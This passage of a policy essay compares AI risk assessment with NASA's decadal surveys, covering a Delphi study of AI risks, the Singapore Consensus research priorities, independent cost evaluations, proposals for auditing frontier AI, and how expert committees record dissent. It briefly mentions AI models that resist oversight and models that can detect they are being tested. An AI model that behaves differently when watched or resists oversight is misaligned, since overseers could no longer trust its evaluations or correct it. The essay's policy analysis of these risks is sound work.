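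The study is the most systematic attempt among these sources to compare AI risks, but it doesn't produce a clear order. The top five risks' average severity scores are within 0.05 points of each other on a five-point scale. Competitive dynamics shares first place on average severity but ranks fourth of the five on the chance of catastrophe. The 95 percent confidence intervals also overlap, running from 16.9 to 26.4 percent for dangerous capabilities and from 12.1 to 24.8 percent for centralization of power.

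Another weakness of the Delphi study is that different groups of people rated different risks, because the experts rated only their own subjects. Comparing their ratings is like comparing the reports of a decadal survey's Mars and giant planets panels and favoring whichever panel was more enthusiastic. Decadal surveys have a committee to correct for this, but the Delphi study had no equivalent.

In one question, Saeri and colleagues did ask every expert to consider all 24 risks and name the three that concerned them most. The answers varied widely, and only 26.8 percent of the experts named the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked eighth on this question but twentieth on severity.

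The severity scale also has to equate very different harms. Its top level starts at either a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, which works out at $100,000 a life. Experts who think mainly about money may therefore reach that level sooner than experts who think mainly about deaths. The scale also puts a global collapse of democracy at the top level, although Saeri and colleagues say it might belong with a much higher death toll. They originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it when a pilot test showed that some risks already cause more damage than that every year.

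The percentages are probably too high, though nobody knows by how much. Saeri and colleagues point out that their respondents were specialists in AI risk, not proven forecasters, and that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also be more worried than their colleagues. Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower figures, from 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030, but they used a far stricter definition of catastrophe, in one case 800 million deaths. The ranking would still hold if all 24 figures were too high by the same factor, but not if specialists in weapons exaggerate more than specialists in privacy.

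The study's most serious limit for setting priorities is that it didn't ask which measures would work or what they would cost. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they ranked perceived danger and left out how easily anyone could reduce it. The two scenarios come close to addressing these questions, and MIT describes the ranking in its *AI Priority Risk View*, an interactive version of the data, as a measure of how much mitigations reduce average severity.

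Nobody defined the mitigations, so each expert may have imagined different policies. The estimated chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell by about 10 points. This could mean that a race is relatively easy to slow down, that measures are already under way, or only that a high estimate has further to fall. The results don't show which explanation is correct.

### Research priorities without an order

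*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists research that funders could pay for. A planning committee of eight, including Yoshua Bengio, drafted this first edition from the first International AI Safety Report and 13 other sets of research priorities. More than 100 people from 11 countries discussed the draft at a conference in April 2025, and the writers revised it several times to reflect points of broad agreement.

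The document sorts technical research into three areas: assessing the risks of AI systems, developing systems that people can trust, and controlling systems after their release. Despite its title, it doesn't rank the areas or the topics within them.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which grew out of a second conference in May 2026, is more selective. It adds a fourth area, the resilience of society, because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention alone wasn't enough. It identifies three subjects as critical after the events of the past year: the misuse of AI, the safety of models that anyone can download, and models that resist oversight. It also lists what experts judge most urgent under seven policy headings, such as cyber misuse, child safety and loss of control.

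These lists contain about 35 research directions, from tests of how much a model helps a would-be attacker to screening of commercial DNA orders, and the writers put none of them first. The astronomers' science panels reached about the same point in 2010, with 20 questions and six discovery areas of equal standing. The panels then gave their list to other panels, which compared projects and costs. The Singapore process has no such second stage, and no sponsor has promised to fund whatever ranks highest.

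Adding a ranking may be hard because the contributors include employees of competing companies and officials of competing governments. The paper emphasizes "areas of mutual interest", where developers give up little by sharing results. That makes it easier to agree on a list, but a ranking would imply that some participants' work could wait.

Some entries contain the kind of information that a ranking would need. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes the science of child safety as fairly mature and identifies getting companies to adopt common standards as the main obstacle. More money for basic research would presumably achieve less there than on loss of control, where researchers still need tests that work even when a model can detect that it is being tested. For downloadable models, the paper describes careful filtering of the training data as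 the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release. It gives no figures for cost or effect in either case, but a committee could begin with judgments like these.

### Why the biggest danger may not come first

A simple calculation with invented figures shows how much depends on the missing information. Suppose risks A and B would each cause 100 units of harm if they happened, and A has a 10 percent chance of happening and B a 2 percent chance. A government can afford one of two equally expensive programs. One would cut the chance of A by 1 percent of its current value, and the other would cut the chance of B by 20 percent of its current value.

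| Invented example | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of happening | 10% | 2% |
| Harm if it happens | 100 | 100 |
| Expected harm (chance × harm) | 10 | 2 |
| Share of the risk that the program removes | 1% | 20% |
| Harm averted (expected harm × share removed) | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Risk A is five times as bad as risk B in expected harm, but the program against B averts four times as much harm for the same money. A government that funded the top entry on a list of dangers would choose the worse program. If the programs had different prices, it would have to divide the harm averted by the cost. The result would be the equivalent of the planetary committee's science return per dollar:

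harm averted per dollar = chance × harm × share removed ÷ cost

The Delphi study offers estimates for the first two terms. The Singapore lists suggest programs, but nobody has estimated what share of a risk each would remove, or what each would cost. These gaps can easily reverse a ranking, because an error in any one term changes the result by the same factor. In the example, the two programs would tie if the one against A removed 4 percent of the risk instead of 1 percent, or if the chance of B were 0.5 percent instead of 2 percent. An error of that size seems quite possible for a safeguard that nobody has tested in real conditions.

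The example applies only to the next program a government funds, because the first program against B may use up the easy gains. It also treats the risks as separate. But a race between developers makes other dangers more likely by encouraging companies to release unsafe systems, and one safeguard in a widely used model could reduce both cyberattacks and disinformation. An assessment should therefore add up each program's effects across all the risks, because picking the best program against each risk separately would undervalue measures that help with many.

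A ranking of dangers still has some use. If a risk is very large and no existing program does much about it, that is a reason to fund research into better programs. Saeri and colleagues suggest that such a risk might also call for a different response, such as restricting the use of the technology or helping society adapt. Current safeguards would be a poor use of money against the invented risk A, but it could be worth looking for new ones.

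### What an AI assessment could rank

Research projects would be the easiest place to start. A study of how much a model helps a novice make a weapon has a definite scope, needs a certain number of people and eventually ends, so a committee can compare it with other studies. A standing assessment could invite research teams to propose specific projects under the Singapore directions and ask panels to rank the projects, as the 2010 astronomers did with their 20 questions. At least one funder would have to name a budget and agree to take the ranking seriously. A committee could also borrow the idea of a reference mission by describing one affordable way to answer each question and leaving researchers free to use a better one if the models changed.

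Protective measures are harder to rank, but a committee could begin by comparing measures against the same risk. If two programs aim to prevent AI-assisted biological attacks, the chance of an attack and the harm it would do are the same in both calculations and cancel out. The committee then needs to know only what share of the risk each program would remove per dollar. It wouldn't have to decide whether a pandemic is worse than the loss of democracy, or rely on an estimate of how likely a pandemic is. Specialist panels could do this within their own subjects, as the planetary panels did.

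Comparing the best biological program with the best cybersecurity program would require all the terms again. A group with broader membership would have to make that comparison. It would also have to assess every risk itself, which the raters in the Delphi study did not do.

The risks themselves could probably be ranked only in broad bands. The Delphi results give some support for a top band that includes dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and centralization of power. All three were among the five highest in average severity and stayed above a 10 percent chance of catastrophe with mitigations in place. The results don't support an order within that band, and numbering the risks from 1 to 24 would suggest more precision than the data have. The bands would also need frequent revision. The experts gave their ratings in autumn 2025, and by July 2026, according to *The 2026 Singapore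 Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, new models had increased the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000 percent.

The main thing an AI risk assessment lacks is evidence about how well safeguards work. The Singapore Consensus still calls for basic measurements, such as how often certain harms occur and how much a model adds to an attacker's abilities. Saeri and colleagues propose another Delphi study, in which experts would rate how effective and practical different mitigations are. This would be quick and would give committees a first set of numbers to debate. But the ratings would still be opinions, and many of the experts best placed to give them work on the safeguards they would be rating.

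## Independent checks on the claims of advocates and developers

The engineers who know most about a proposed spacecraft usually want NASA to pay for it, so survey committees can't rely only on a mission team's own cost estimate. Since the 2010 astronomy survey, committees have had an outside contractor carry out a cost and technical evaluation (CATE).

### Why the proposers' figures lost credibility

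Cost overruns on the James Webb Space Telescope and the Curiosity rover caused much of the damage. The 2001 astronomy survey had recommended Webb, and Curiosity grew out of a concept in the 2003 planetary survey. According to the National Academies' 2015 review, early estimates badly understated how hard Webb would be to build. NASA then underfunded the project until 2011, which delayed the launch and raised the cost further. Webb eventually needed more money than NASA's astrophysics division had, and the agency gave it a separate budget line. Curiosity's design and cost also changed a great deal between the 2003 survey and the rover's launch in 2011.

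Mission teams could underestimate costs without lying. Setting aside money for unforeseen trouble made a mission look more expensive than rival missions, so few teams did it. The National Academies call this an "insidious disincentive". Missions in the same field share a budget, so the scientists who pay for an overrun are often not the ones who caused it.

In 2006 a National Academies committee found that major missions were costing far more than the surveys had estimated. The overruns had disrupted the planned balance between large, medium and small missions. Participants in a workshop that year suggested that a survey should estimate the costs of all its missions by the same method, so that a committee could compare them fairly. The Academies tried this in 2007 on five missions in NASA's Beyond Einstein program, comparing the mission teams' cost estimates with independent ones before recommending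 which to launch first.

In the NASA Authorization Act of 2008, Congress required surveys to include, "wherever possible", independent estimates of technical readiness and of life-cycle cost, which covers development, construction, launch and operation. The Academies hired the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that advises the government on space systems, and together they devised CATE.

### How a design becomes a price

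An evaluation starts with one specific design. The contractor's engineers identify the four to six technical risks most likely to keep the mission from doing its job. For the Europa orbiter in the 2011 planetary survey, these included Jupiter's radiation, the uncertain weight of the shielding against it, and the supply of plutonium for the spacecraft's generators. The engineers also check whether the planned rocket can lift the spacecraft, and they rate the design's overall risk from low to high.

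Estimators then find similar instruments and spacecraft from past missions, adjust their known costs for differences from the new design, and check the result against statistical models. They use several methods so that no single database can bias the estimate.

Unlike an ordinary independent estimate, CATE also prices changes that the engineers haven't made yet, because designs at this stage almost always grow. The National Academies cite a study of 20 space missions in which weight rose by an average of 37 percent between early design and launch, cost by 56 percent and schedule by 38 percent. The contractor therefore adds as many as three "threats" to the estimate. For the design threat, it prices the mission again with a heavier spacecraft that needs more power. For the schedule threat, it estimates a likely delay and what the project would spend in that time. The launch threat is the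 extra price of a bigger rocket.

The Aerospace Corporation's *WFIRST and AFTA CATE Results* (2014), a set of slides, includes a worked example for an unnamed nuclear-powered mission.

| Cost, in billions of dollars | Project team | Aerospace Corporation |
|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Instruments | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Rocket | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Management, operations and other items | 1.0 | 1.3 |
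| Reserves | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| **Total before threats** | **3.4** | **4.8** |
| Schedule threat | | 0.3 |
| Design threat | | 0.5 |
| Launch threat | | 0.3 |
| **Total** | **3.4** | **5.9** |

The contractor's total is 71 percent higher than the team's, and the threats make up a little under half of the difference. Project teams object most to the design threat, because they are defending their current design. When the Aerospace Corporation works for a survey committee, it doesn't negotiate its figure with the teams.

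The committee receives a curve showing how likely the mission is to stay within each possible cost. Committees have used the 70th percentile, the cost that the mission has an estimated 70 percent chance of staying within. They need the price because the same scientific results might be good value at $500 million but poor value at $1 billion.

If a mission would cost too much, the committee can ask for a smaller version and have it evaluated in a second round. Members of the survey committee and its panels tell the contractor which parts of a mission the scientists could give up. The Europa orbiter was estimated to cost $4.7 billion, more than the planetary program could afford alongside its other work, so the committee recommended it only in a cheaper form.

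### Too few evaluations, too late

The 2010 astronomy survey evaluated 17 concepts, of which eight were space missions costing between $1 billion and $9 billion and nine were ground-based projects. The 2011 planetary survey evaluated 15 missions. In the 2013 solar and space physics survey, engineers spent five weeks on preliminary designs for 12 ideas, and the panels and committee chose six for a full evaluation. Three reduced versions followed. The surveys did not evaluate projects below a cost cutoff, which was between $350 million and $750 million, depending on the survey.

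These numbers are small compared with the hundreds of ideas that scientists submit. Full evaluations are slow and expensive, so a committee has to choose its candidates before it knows what they cost. If a favorite then turns out to be unaffordable, the committee has little time to get an estimate for a cheaper idea it dropped months earlier. The need for a design that can be priced also pushes committees towards the excessive detail that NASA's managers complained about.

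International missions are another gap. A survey could skip the evaluation if the American share of a mission fell below the cutoff, even when the mission as a whole was risky.

The 2015 review proposed a quick first pass over most or all of the concepts, with cost estimates accurate only to within a factor of two or three, and a full evaluation only for the finalists. At a factor of three, a mission estimated at $1 billion could cost anywhere from about $330 million to $3 billion. That is too imprecise for choosing between two similar missions, but the first pass would identify a $9 billion mission early, and no science division at NASA had more than about $1.8 billion a year to spend. The proposal seems right for any assessment that has many candidates and little money for checking them.

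The review found wide support for keeping CATE, but one of the reviewers worked for the contractor. The later costs of the evaluated missions are therefore better evidence of whether CATE works.

### What happened to the Roman telescope

The 2010 astronomy survey ranked the Nancy Grace Roman Space Telescope, then called WFIRST, first among large space missions. It was supposed to launch in 2020 but launched on August 30, 2026. Astronomy's *Roman Space Telescope lifts off* (2026) says it launched "ahead of schedule and under budget", which is true relative to the budget and schedule NASA set in 2021, but not relative to the evaluation the survey relied on.

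| Year | Stage | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Evaluation for the survey, with a 1.5-meter telescope | $1.6 billion (2010 dollars) |
| 2013 | Evaluation of a redesign with a 2.4-meter telescope | $2.1 billion (2012 dollars) |
| 2016 | NASA's projection, with an added instrument and a new orbit | $2.6 to $2.8 billion (2015 dollars) |
| 2017 | Before NASA cut the mission back | $3.6 billion |
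| 2021 | NASA's revised plan after the pandemic | $4.3 billion |

The last figure is 2.7 times the first, but part of the difference is inflation. Scientific American's *NASA's Dark-Energy Probe Faces Cost Crisis* equated an estimate of $3.2 billion with $2.4 billion in 2010 dollars. At the same rate, $4.3 billion would be about $3.2 billion in 2010 dollars, or twice the original evaluation. The true ratio is probably somewhat lower, because NASA spent much of the money later, when prices were higher.

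Another part of the difference comes from NASA building a different telescope. In 2012 the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, offered NASA two telescopes it no longer needed. The Aerospace Corporation calculated that using one would cut the cost of the telescope itself from $201 million to $120 million. But the new design weighed three times as much, including fuel, and Aerospace added $186 million in case it needed a bigger rocket. By 2015 NASA's plans included the bigger rocket. A National Academies committee had also used Aerospace's evaluation to warn that the redesigned mission carried a significantly higher risk of cost growth.

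NASA then added a coronagraph, an instrument that blocks a star's light so that astronomers can see planets near it. The coronagraph and an extra year of operations together cost about $350 million. In 2015 NASA calculated that the mission as first conceived would still have cost only $1.8 billion, which matched the survey's figure after inflation. The National Academies' *New Worlds, New Horizons* (2016), a midterm assessment of the survey, accepted this account of the cost growth up to 2015. However, NASA's calculation drew on a new evaluation by the same contractor, and it can't be tested against an actual cost because nobody will build the original version.

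Roman is therefore a mixed result for CATE. The evaluations were good at spotting engineering problems, such as the one with the rocket. They are also supposed to predict the cost of the final spacecraft, allowing for changes along the way, but the first prediction was far off. An allowance based on past growth can cover a spacecraft that gets heavier, but not an agency's decision to build something more ambitious.

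The error may have affected the ranking, because the survey committee gave Roman's moderate cost and fairly low risk as reasons for putting it first. LISA, a gravitational-wave observatory that ranked third, would have cost the United States an estimated $1.5 billion. The committee might have chosen differently if it had expected Roman to cost twice as much as LISA, although LISA's estimate could have been just as wrong.

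Later estimates were more accurate. NASA Watch's *GAO Report on Roman Space Telescope* records that the estimated cost rose from $3.9 billion to $4.3 billion in May 2021, which NASA attributed to the pandemic. As the launch approached, The Space Review reported that the mission was still within that total and eight months ahead of its deadline. By then the design was settled, but the survey had ranked the mission more than a decade earlier.

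Giant ground-based telescopes were a harder test, because the contractor had never evaluated one and had few past cases to use. The 2015 review still found that the contractor's forecasts for two of them, including their cost growth, had been about right. Neither telescope was close to finished at the time, so this evidence is encouraging but not conclusive.

### Which claims an AI evaluator would check

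Developers of frontier AI make claims about what a model can do, how well its safeguards work, and how much risk remains with those safeguards in place. Outsiders can check claims about capabilities by giving the model tasks, and claims about safeguards by trying to break the safeguards. Claims about the remaining risk are predictions about the world after release, so tests of the model alone cannot settle them.

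The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, lists three main functions of outside assessments, including confirmation and robustness. A confirmatory assessment examines how the developer ran its tests and whether the results support its conclusions, while a robustness assessment applies independent methods. CATE is closer to a robustness assessment, since the contractor takes the team's design but makes its own estimate. Confirmation is cheaper, but an assessor who only reviews the developer's tests may miss a danger the developer didn't think to test for.

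An AI evaluator would need more cooperation than the Aerospace Corporation did. A team that wanted a place in the ranking had good reason to share its design with the corporation. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* points out that private companies control most of the data and computing power that an outside AI audit requires. The government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, works through voluntary agreements with these companies.

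The likely direction of error is also less clear for AI risks than for mission costs. Mission teams nearly always estimate too low, so an independent estimator who raises the figure will usually make it more accurate. AI developers have reasons to play down a danger, but they may also gain from describing their products as frighteningly capable. In April 2026 Anthropic said that its Claude Mythos Preview model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and it then limited the model's release. That claim may well have been accurate. But because such claims could err in either direction, evaluators can't correct them by adding a standard margin and have to test each one.

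### From a capability to a risk

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes what would be the AI counterpart of a cost estimate. A risk model sets out each step from a source of danger to actual harm, then estimates the likelihood and severity of that scenario. Most published estimates for AI only measure capabilities, which Touzet and colleagues regard as an input to the calculation, much as a spacecraft's weight is an input to its cost estimate. Whether an AI model that can write malicious code causes damage also depends on who uses it, which targets they choose and how well those targets are defended.

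Nuclear engineers have modeled risk this way for decades, as NASA did during the Apollo program. The method works best for systems whose parts have known failure rates. An engineer assessing a power grid, for example, can list the generators, transformers and breakers, find out how often each kind fails, and combine the figures. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains that nobody can yet break a modern AI system down like this. A capable system may also fail in ways its designers never listed.

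Assessors lack a base rate, which is how often something has happened in comparable past cases. When base rates are unavailable, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend using broad probability bands, such as one for each power of ten, and recording the assumptions behind each choice. This is honest, but the uncertainty grows quickly when an estimate combines several steps. Suppose an assessor wants to estimate the chance that a model contributes to a certain kind of attack within a year. Somebody has to attempt the attack, the safeguards have to fail, and the attack has to succeed. If the assessor can say only that each step has a chance of between 1 and 10 percent, the combined chance is between one in a million and one in a thousand.

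That is a thousandfold range. By comparison, even CATE's proposed rough pass would be accurate to a factor of two or three. If the three errors are unrelated, they would partly cancel out, so the true figure is less likely to be near either end. But they may well be related, because a skilled group is more likely both to get past the safeguards and to carry out the attack. Touzet and colleagues find that published work on AI tends to neglect such links.

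Risk models can still be useful when the final number is this vague. Anyone who writes out the steps can see which one contributes most to the uncertainty, and a funder can pay for research on that step. Assessors who use the same scenario for two AI models can also compare them on the steps where they differ, even if nobody knows the overall risk of either. But if an assessor reports only the final band, a committee can do very little with it.

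### Who could do the checking

The United States already has a process for testing AI models before release, but little about it is public. Under Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, security agencies must develop classified tests of models' cyber capabilities. If a model passes a threshold, the government asks its developer for access up to 30 days before the model goes to a first group of "trusted partners". Brianna Rosen of IAPS, an AI policy think tank, considers the order an important step towards managing these risks more systematically. The Information reported in November that officials would not disclose details (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026).

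The National Security Agency helps set the tests, and its director alone decides which models meet the threshold. A memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) objects that no outside expert could catch a mistake. A harmless model might be held up for no benefit, or a dangerous one might be released without the safeguards it needed. Developers also can't see what the tests measure or whether every company gets the same treatment, which gives them less reason to take part in a voluntary scheme.

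The memo proposes that federally funded research and development centers do the testing. Universities or nonprofits run these centers for a government sponsor, as with MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The centers have secure facilities and staff who already do classified work, and their contracts limit what they can do for anyone else, so an AI company can't become an important client. For each standard, a center would test the model and report that the model exceeds the threshold, that it doesn't, or that the result is undetermined. The NSA's director would still make the decision. The memo suggests budgeting $30 million to $75 million for the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that.

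This is the closest of the current proposals to CATE, whose evaluations are done by the Aerospace Corporation, which also operates a federally funded center. But the proposal covers only the technical half of CATE. A center would report whether a model can do something dangerous, and nobody would estimate how much harm is likely to follow. The proposal also covers only cyber capabilities, and the reports would be classified, so a public body such as the UN panel couldn't use them.

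Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests that the government could make the process a little more open by publishing the level of capability or computing power that triggers a review, while keeping the tests secret. Export controls on computer chips already work roughly like this, with public limits on processor speed. Developers would know when a review was coming, but outsiders still couldn't judge the quality of the review.

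Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have also agreed to hire their own external auditors by December 31, 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The agreement falls under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until January 31, 2027, so the auditors may start work before they know what to check against. Illinois will be the first American state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

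*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for rigorous outside assessment of safety and security practices at the leading AI companies. If these audits resemble financial ones, they will mainly establish whether a company followed its own procedures. That would be useful to know, but a company could follow a weak procedure perfectly, and an auditor paid by the company has a conflict of interest. A standing assessment would also need auditors to report results that can be compared across companies. The Aerospace Corporation could provide comparable results for missions because it was the only contractor evaluating them and used the same method for all.

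### What CATE can't do without past cases

Much of CATE doesn't depend on history. A standing assessment could hire evaluators with no stake in the result, have them use one method for every developer, and ask them for a short list of the most serious weaknesses in each model. Developers could fix the weaknesses and resubmit the model, as mission teams do with a smaller design. The assessment could also check many models quickly and then a few thoroughly.

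The step that converts technical problems into a common unit does not work for AI. The Aerospace Corporation can put a dollar figure on a heavy spacecraft because it knows how much weight earlier missions gained and how that affected their costs. An AI evaluator who finds a hole in a safeguard has no comparable record of how often such holes lead to harm, or how much. The 70th percentile is also meaningless if nobody has the data to draw the curve. A committee would therefore learn which safeguards are weak, but not whether strengthening one would avert more harm than spending the same money elsewhere.

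The forecasts for ground telescopes suggest that a limited record can support an estimate when the new case resembles older ones. AI-assisted fraud and cyberattacks are therefore the best candidates for specific estimates, because both crimes existed before AI and caused measurable losses. Loss of control over an AI system has almost no large-scale precedent, so an evaluator should probably give only a broad range for it or no number at all.

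A standing AI assessment could build some of the missing record by writing down each developer's claims at release and checking them a few months later. Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) have done the same for NASA's major projects since 2009, publishing reports that let anyone compare what the agency promised with what it delivered. GAO's *NASA* (2026) finds that three of 18 projects in development reported cost overruns in the past year, totaling $501.4 million. An AI assessment might find, for instance, that within 90 days outsiders defeat a third of the safeguards that developers call robust. Evaluators could then apply that rate to the next such claim, much as the Aerospace Corporation adds to the estimated weight of a new design.

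AI developers release models far more often than NASA launches telescopes, so the cases would accumulate quickly. They would also become outdated sooner, because a safeguard that worked on last year's model may fail on a more capable one. Almost all the recorded failures would be small, and it would be hard to estimate from them how often a very large one might happen. The government's pre-release tests could supply many of the cases, but only if officials published at least the claims they had checked and how many were wrong.

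## How disagreement is recorded or removed

After two years of meetings, scientists on a survey committee still disagree about priorities, such as whether finding planets like Earth matters more than measuring dark energy. An outside contractor can correct a mission's cost estimate but can't settle these questions. The committee nevertheless has to publish one text in the name of all its members, and much of what they argued about never appears in print.

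### One telescope in the 2010 survey

The Space Interferometry Mission (SIM) would have measured the positions of nearby stars precisely enough to detect the slight wobble that a planet like Earth gives its star. The astronomy surveys of 1991 and 2001 both endorsed it. According to NASA Watch, Congress cited those endorsements when it gave SIM $60 million, which was $38.4 million more than the administration had requested. SIM had to compete again in 2010 and lost.

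Disagreement first enters a survey through white papers, where scientists can argue for whatever they like. The National Research Council's *Panel Reports—New Worlds, New Horizons in Astronomy and Astrophysics* (2011) reports 324 on scientific questions alone. The five science panels that read them were told not to advocate specific missions, so the choice between SIM and its rivals fell to the panel on space telescopes. Its 17 members read nearly 100 further submissions, including what they called "thought-provoking manifestos on process and principles".

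The National Research Council's *Report of the Panel on Electromagnetic Observations from Space* (2011) ranked a mission to study planets around other stars third of three large projects, behind WFIRST, now the Roman telescope, and an X-ray observatory. The panel didn't settle which planet mission to build. It described SIM Lite, a reduced version of SIM, and two other techniques, blocking out a star's light and watching planets cross in front of their stars. It recommended that NASA hold a competition around the middle of the decade and start the winner if there was money. Readers can see which question the panel left open, what the options were, and when it expected to know more.

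The survey committee left SIM off its list of recommended missions. Its report came out in a separate volume from the panels' reports, which have no official standing. The panel reports show how the specialists reasoned, but they can't include the committee's reasons for departing from a panel's advice, because the panels did their work first. The final version of the next astronomy survey, the National Academies' *Pathways to Discovery in Astronomy and Astrophysics for the 2020s* (2023), includes the panel reports as appendices, which at least makes them easier to compare with the committee's report.

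### Closed meetings and confidential reviews

The public record largely stops when the committee begins to deliberate. Within ten days of a closed meeting, the National Academies post a summary of who attended and which topics were discussed, but not what anyone concluded. EPA's *NRC Report Development Procedures* (2016) reproduces a 2005 booklet for new committee members that explains the secrecy. Conclusions can change until the final sign-off, and an early briefing might tie the committee to a position that the evidence doesn't support. If a sponsor saw a draft, critics could also say that the sponsor had approved it.

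Outside reviewers get the last chance to object, though they assess only the reasoning and don't endorse the result. The committee must answer every comment in writing but can keep a choice that a reviewer dislikes. The National Academies also ask reviewers to check that the committee acknowledges when a recommendation rests mainly on value judgments.

The National Academies publish the names of a report's reviewers but not their comments. Under the Academies' *Principles and Practices That Guide Our Work*, drafts and review documents stay confidential even after the report is out, so readers can't tell whether many of the reviewers thought the main argument was weak.

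Secrecy makes it easier to criticize a colleague's project or change sides, but the Academies could publish the main objections and the committee's answers without naming the critics. An AI assessment should probably do this, because its readers need to know which claims drew serious objections.

### The right to dissent

A committee member who still disagrees at the end "has the right to issue a dissenting opinion to the report", according to the National Academies' *Our Study Process*. The 2005 booklet tells members to aim for consensus, but not if that would substantially weaken their conclusions. It suggests that explaining a disagreement may be more useful than a unanimous text too limited to help anyone. It also calls risk assessments some of the hardest studies, and asks their committees to separate what the evidence shows from their own judgments.

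Most committees still end up unanimous. There is no known case of a signed dissent in a decadal survey, but a National Academies report on scientific misconduct included one. In that report's *Minority Statement* (1992), the dissenters objected that the committee had not agreed on a definition of misconduct, although clear boundaries were a main goal of the report. They also thought that the government should stay out of cases of sloppiness or disputed authorship. Readers can see from their statement which parts of the report to treat with care.

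The best figures on how often experts use a right to file minority reports come from medicine. Between 1977 and 2013, the US National Institutes of Health convened expert panels on contested medical questions and allowed such reports. In *Minority Reports*, the philosopher Dang (2023) counts three minority reports in more than 160 panel reports, or less than 2 percent.

The low number may partly mean that the right to dissent works even when nobody uses it. Dang quotes the Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who found that an impressive dissent led the justice writing for the majority to refine the opinion. Similarly, a psychology project in which 21 laboratories tested whether facial expressions affect emotions recruited both believers and skeptics, and its organizers promised to publish any substantial dissent. Nobody submitted one, because the main text had dealt with the objections.

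Members of a decadal survey have stronger reasons to keep quiet. Dissenters would be breaking with colleagues who may later judge their grant applications, and they might give a budget official an excuse to cut the whole program. If a right to dissent depends on someone volunteering to accept these risks, some real disagreements will go unrecorded.

### What the losers did

SIM's supporters took their case to the public. The Space Review's *SIM and the "ready, aim, aim" syndrome*, a 2010 opinion article, accused the survey committee of ending the search for nearby Earths and mentioning SIM only in footnotes. It pointed out that SIM's engineers had built hardware, whereas WFIRST existed only on paper. It also put the cost of WFIRST at $2 billion and of finishing SIM at about $1 billion. Both figures look far too low. The budget for WFIRST, later renamed Roman, reached $4.3 billion, and the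 survey's independent cost evaluation had put the cost of SIM Lite from 2010 onward at about $1.9 billion.

The following April, Save SIM's *The Need for An Exoplanet Astrometry Mission* (2011) cited the panel report to criticize the committee. This campaign blog quoted the panel as "enthusiastic" about SIM Lite and called it surprising that the committee had ignored the mission, but the panel had listed SIM Lite as one of several candidates. By then the blog was already discussing SIM's "demise". The campaign was public advocacy, and it is unclear whether the same people also lobbied Congress.

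The 2015 review of the survey process found no evidence of widespread dissatisfaction and reported that nobody who contacted its committee had called a survey's outcome arbitrary. However, the National Academies had drawn mainly on survey participants and officials for the review, while people who felt the process had failed them were complaining elsewhere. The review's chair, Alan Dressler, had also chaired the panel that considered the Space Interferometry Mission.

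SOFIA, an infrared telescope that flew in a Boeing 747, shows how much influence a survey's recommendation can have. NASA tried to end the mission in its budget requests for 2015, 2021 and 2022, and Congress restored the money each time, according to SpaceNews. Then the 2021 astronomy survey also recommended closing SOFIA. Paul Hertz of NASA said that recommendation was what had changed, and NASA ended the mission in 2022. AIP's *SOFIA and Loss Cutting* notes that SOFIA was eight years into a planned 20 years of operation.

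SOFIA's managers disputed the evidence behind the survey's verdict. In the slides *Decadal Survey*, Meixner (2021), the mission's director of science operations, called the survey's facts out of date. SpaceNews reported that Meixner had offered the committee an update but had been unable to give one. Meixner had an obvious interest in the outcome, and any committee has to stop taking evidence at some point. But the people criticized in a confidential draft can't check its facts. AI assessors could send developers the factual passages about their own models to check, while withholding the conclusions.

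### Why Congress wants a single answer

Few people in Washington make decisions about space science, and none do it full-time. In *Beyond the decadal surveys*, Callahan (2019) counts fewer than 30 members of Congress on the subcommittees that authorize NASA's programs and fewer than ten staff in the relevant branch of the White House budget office. When scientists ask these officials for money, the officials ask what it is for and whether the experts agree. Callahan, who worked in space policy for about a decade, writes that they value a survey partly as a sign that the field is united.

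John Culberson, who chaired the House subcommittee that funds NASA, secured more than $1.2 billion over six years for two missions to Europa. The planetary survey had ranked one of them, a series of flybys, second among large missions, but had recommended only further study of the other, a lander. After Culberson lost his seat in 2018, the flyby mission continued but the lander stalled. Callahan attributes the difference partly to the survey and partly to NASA having already committed itself to the flybys.

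Surveys have protected other missions too. SpacePolicyOnline's *Decadal Surveys Front and Center at House Hearing* (2019) reports that Congress repeatedly refused to let the Trump administration cancel WFIRST and two Earth science missions that surveys had recommended.

This is a good argument for a single voice when a government has one decision to make, such as which spacecraft to build next, but it is weaker for AI risk. No agency is waiting to carry out the UN panel's first choice, and different governments will use the same report for different decisions. A government considering an expensive precaution needs to know how bad things could get, and the view most experts share may not include that.

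### What consensus did to sea-level forecasts

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the world's governments, has a more elaborate procedure. Scientists write the full report, and government delegates then approve its summary for policymakers line by line. The scientists attend and can reject wording that contradicts the report. Governments can't easily disown a text they have approved, but any of them can hold up a sentence it dislikes. Unlike the National Academies, the IPCC also publishes its reviewers' comments and the authors' replies.

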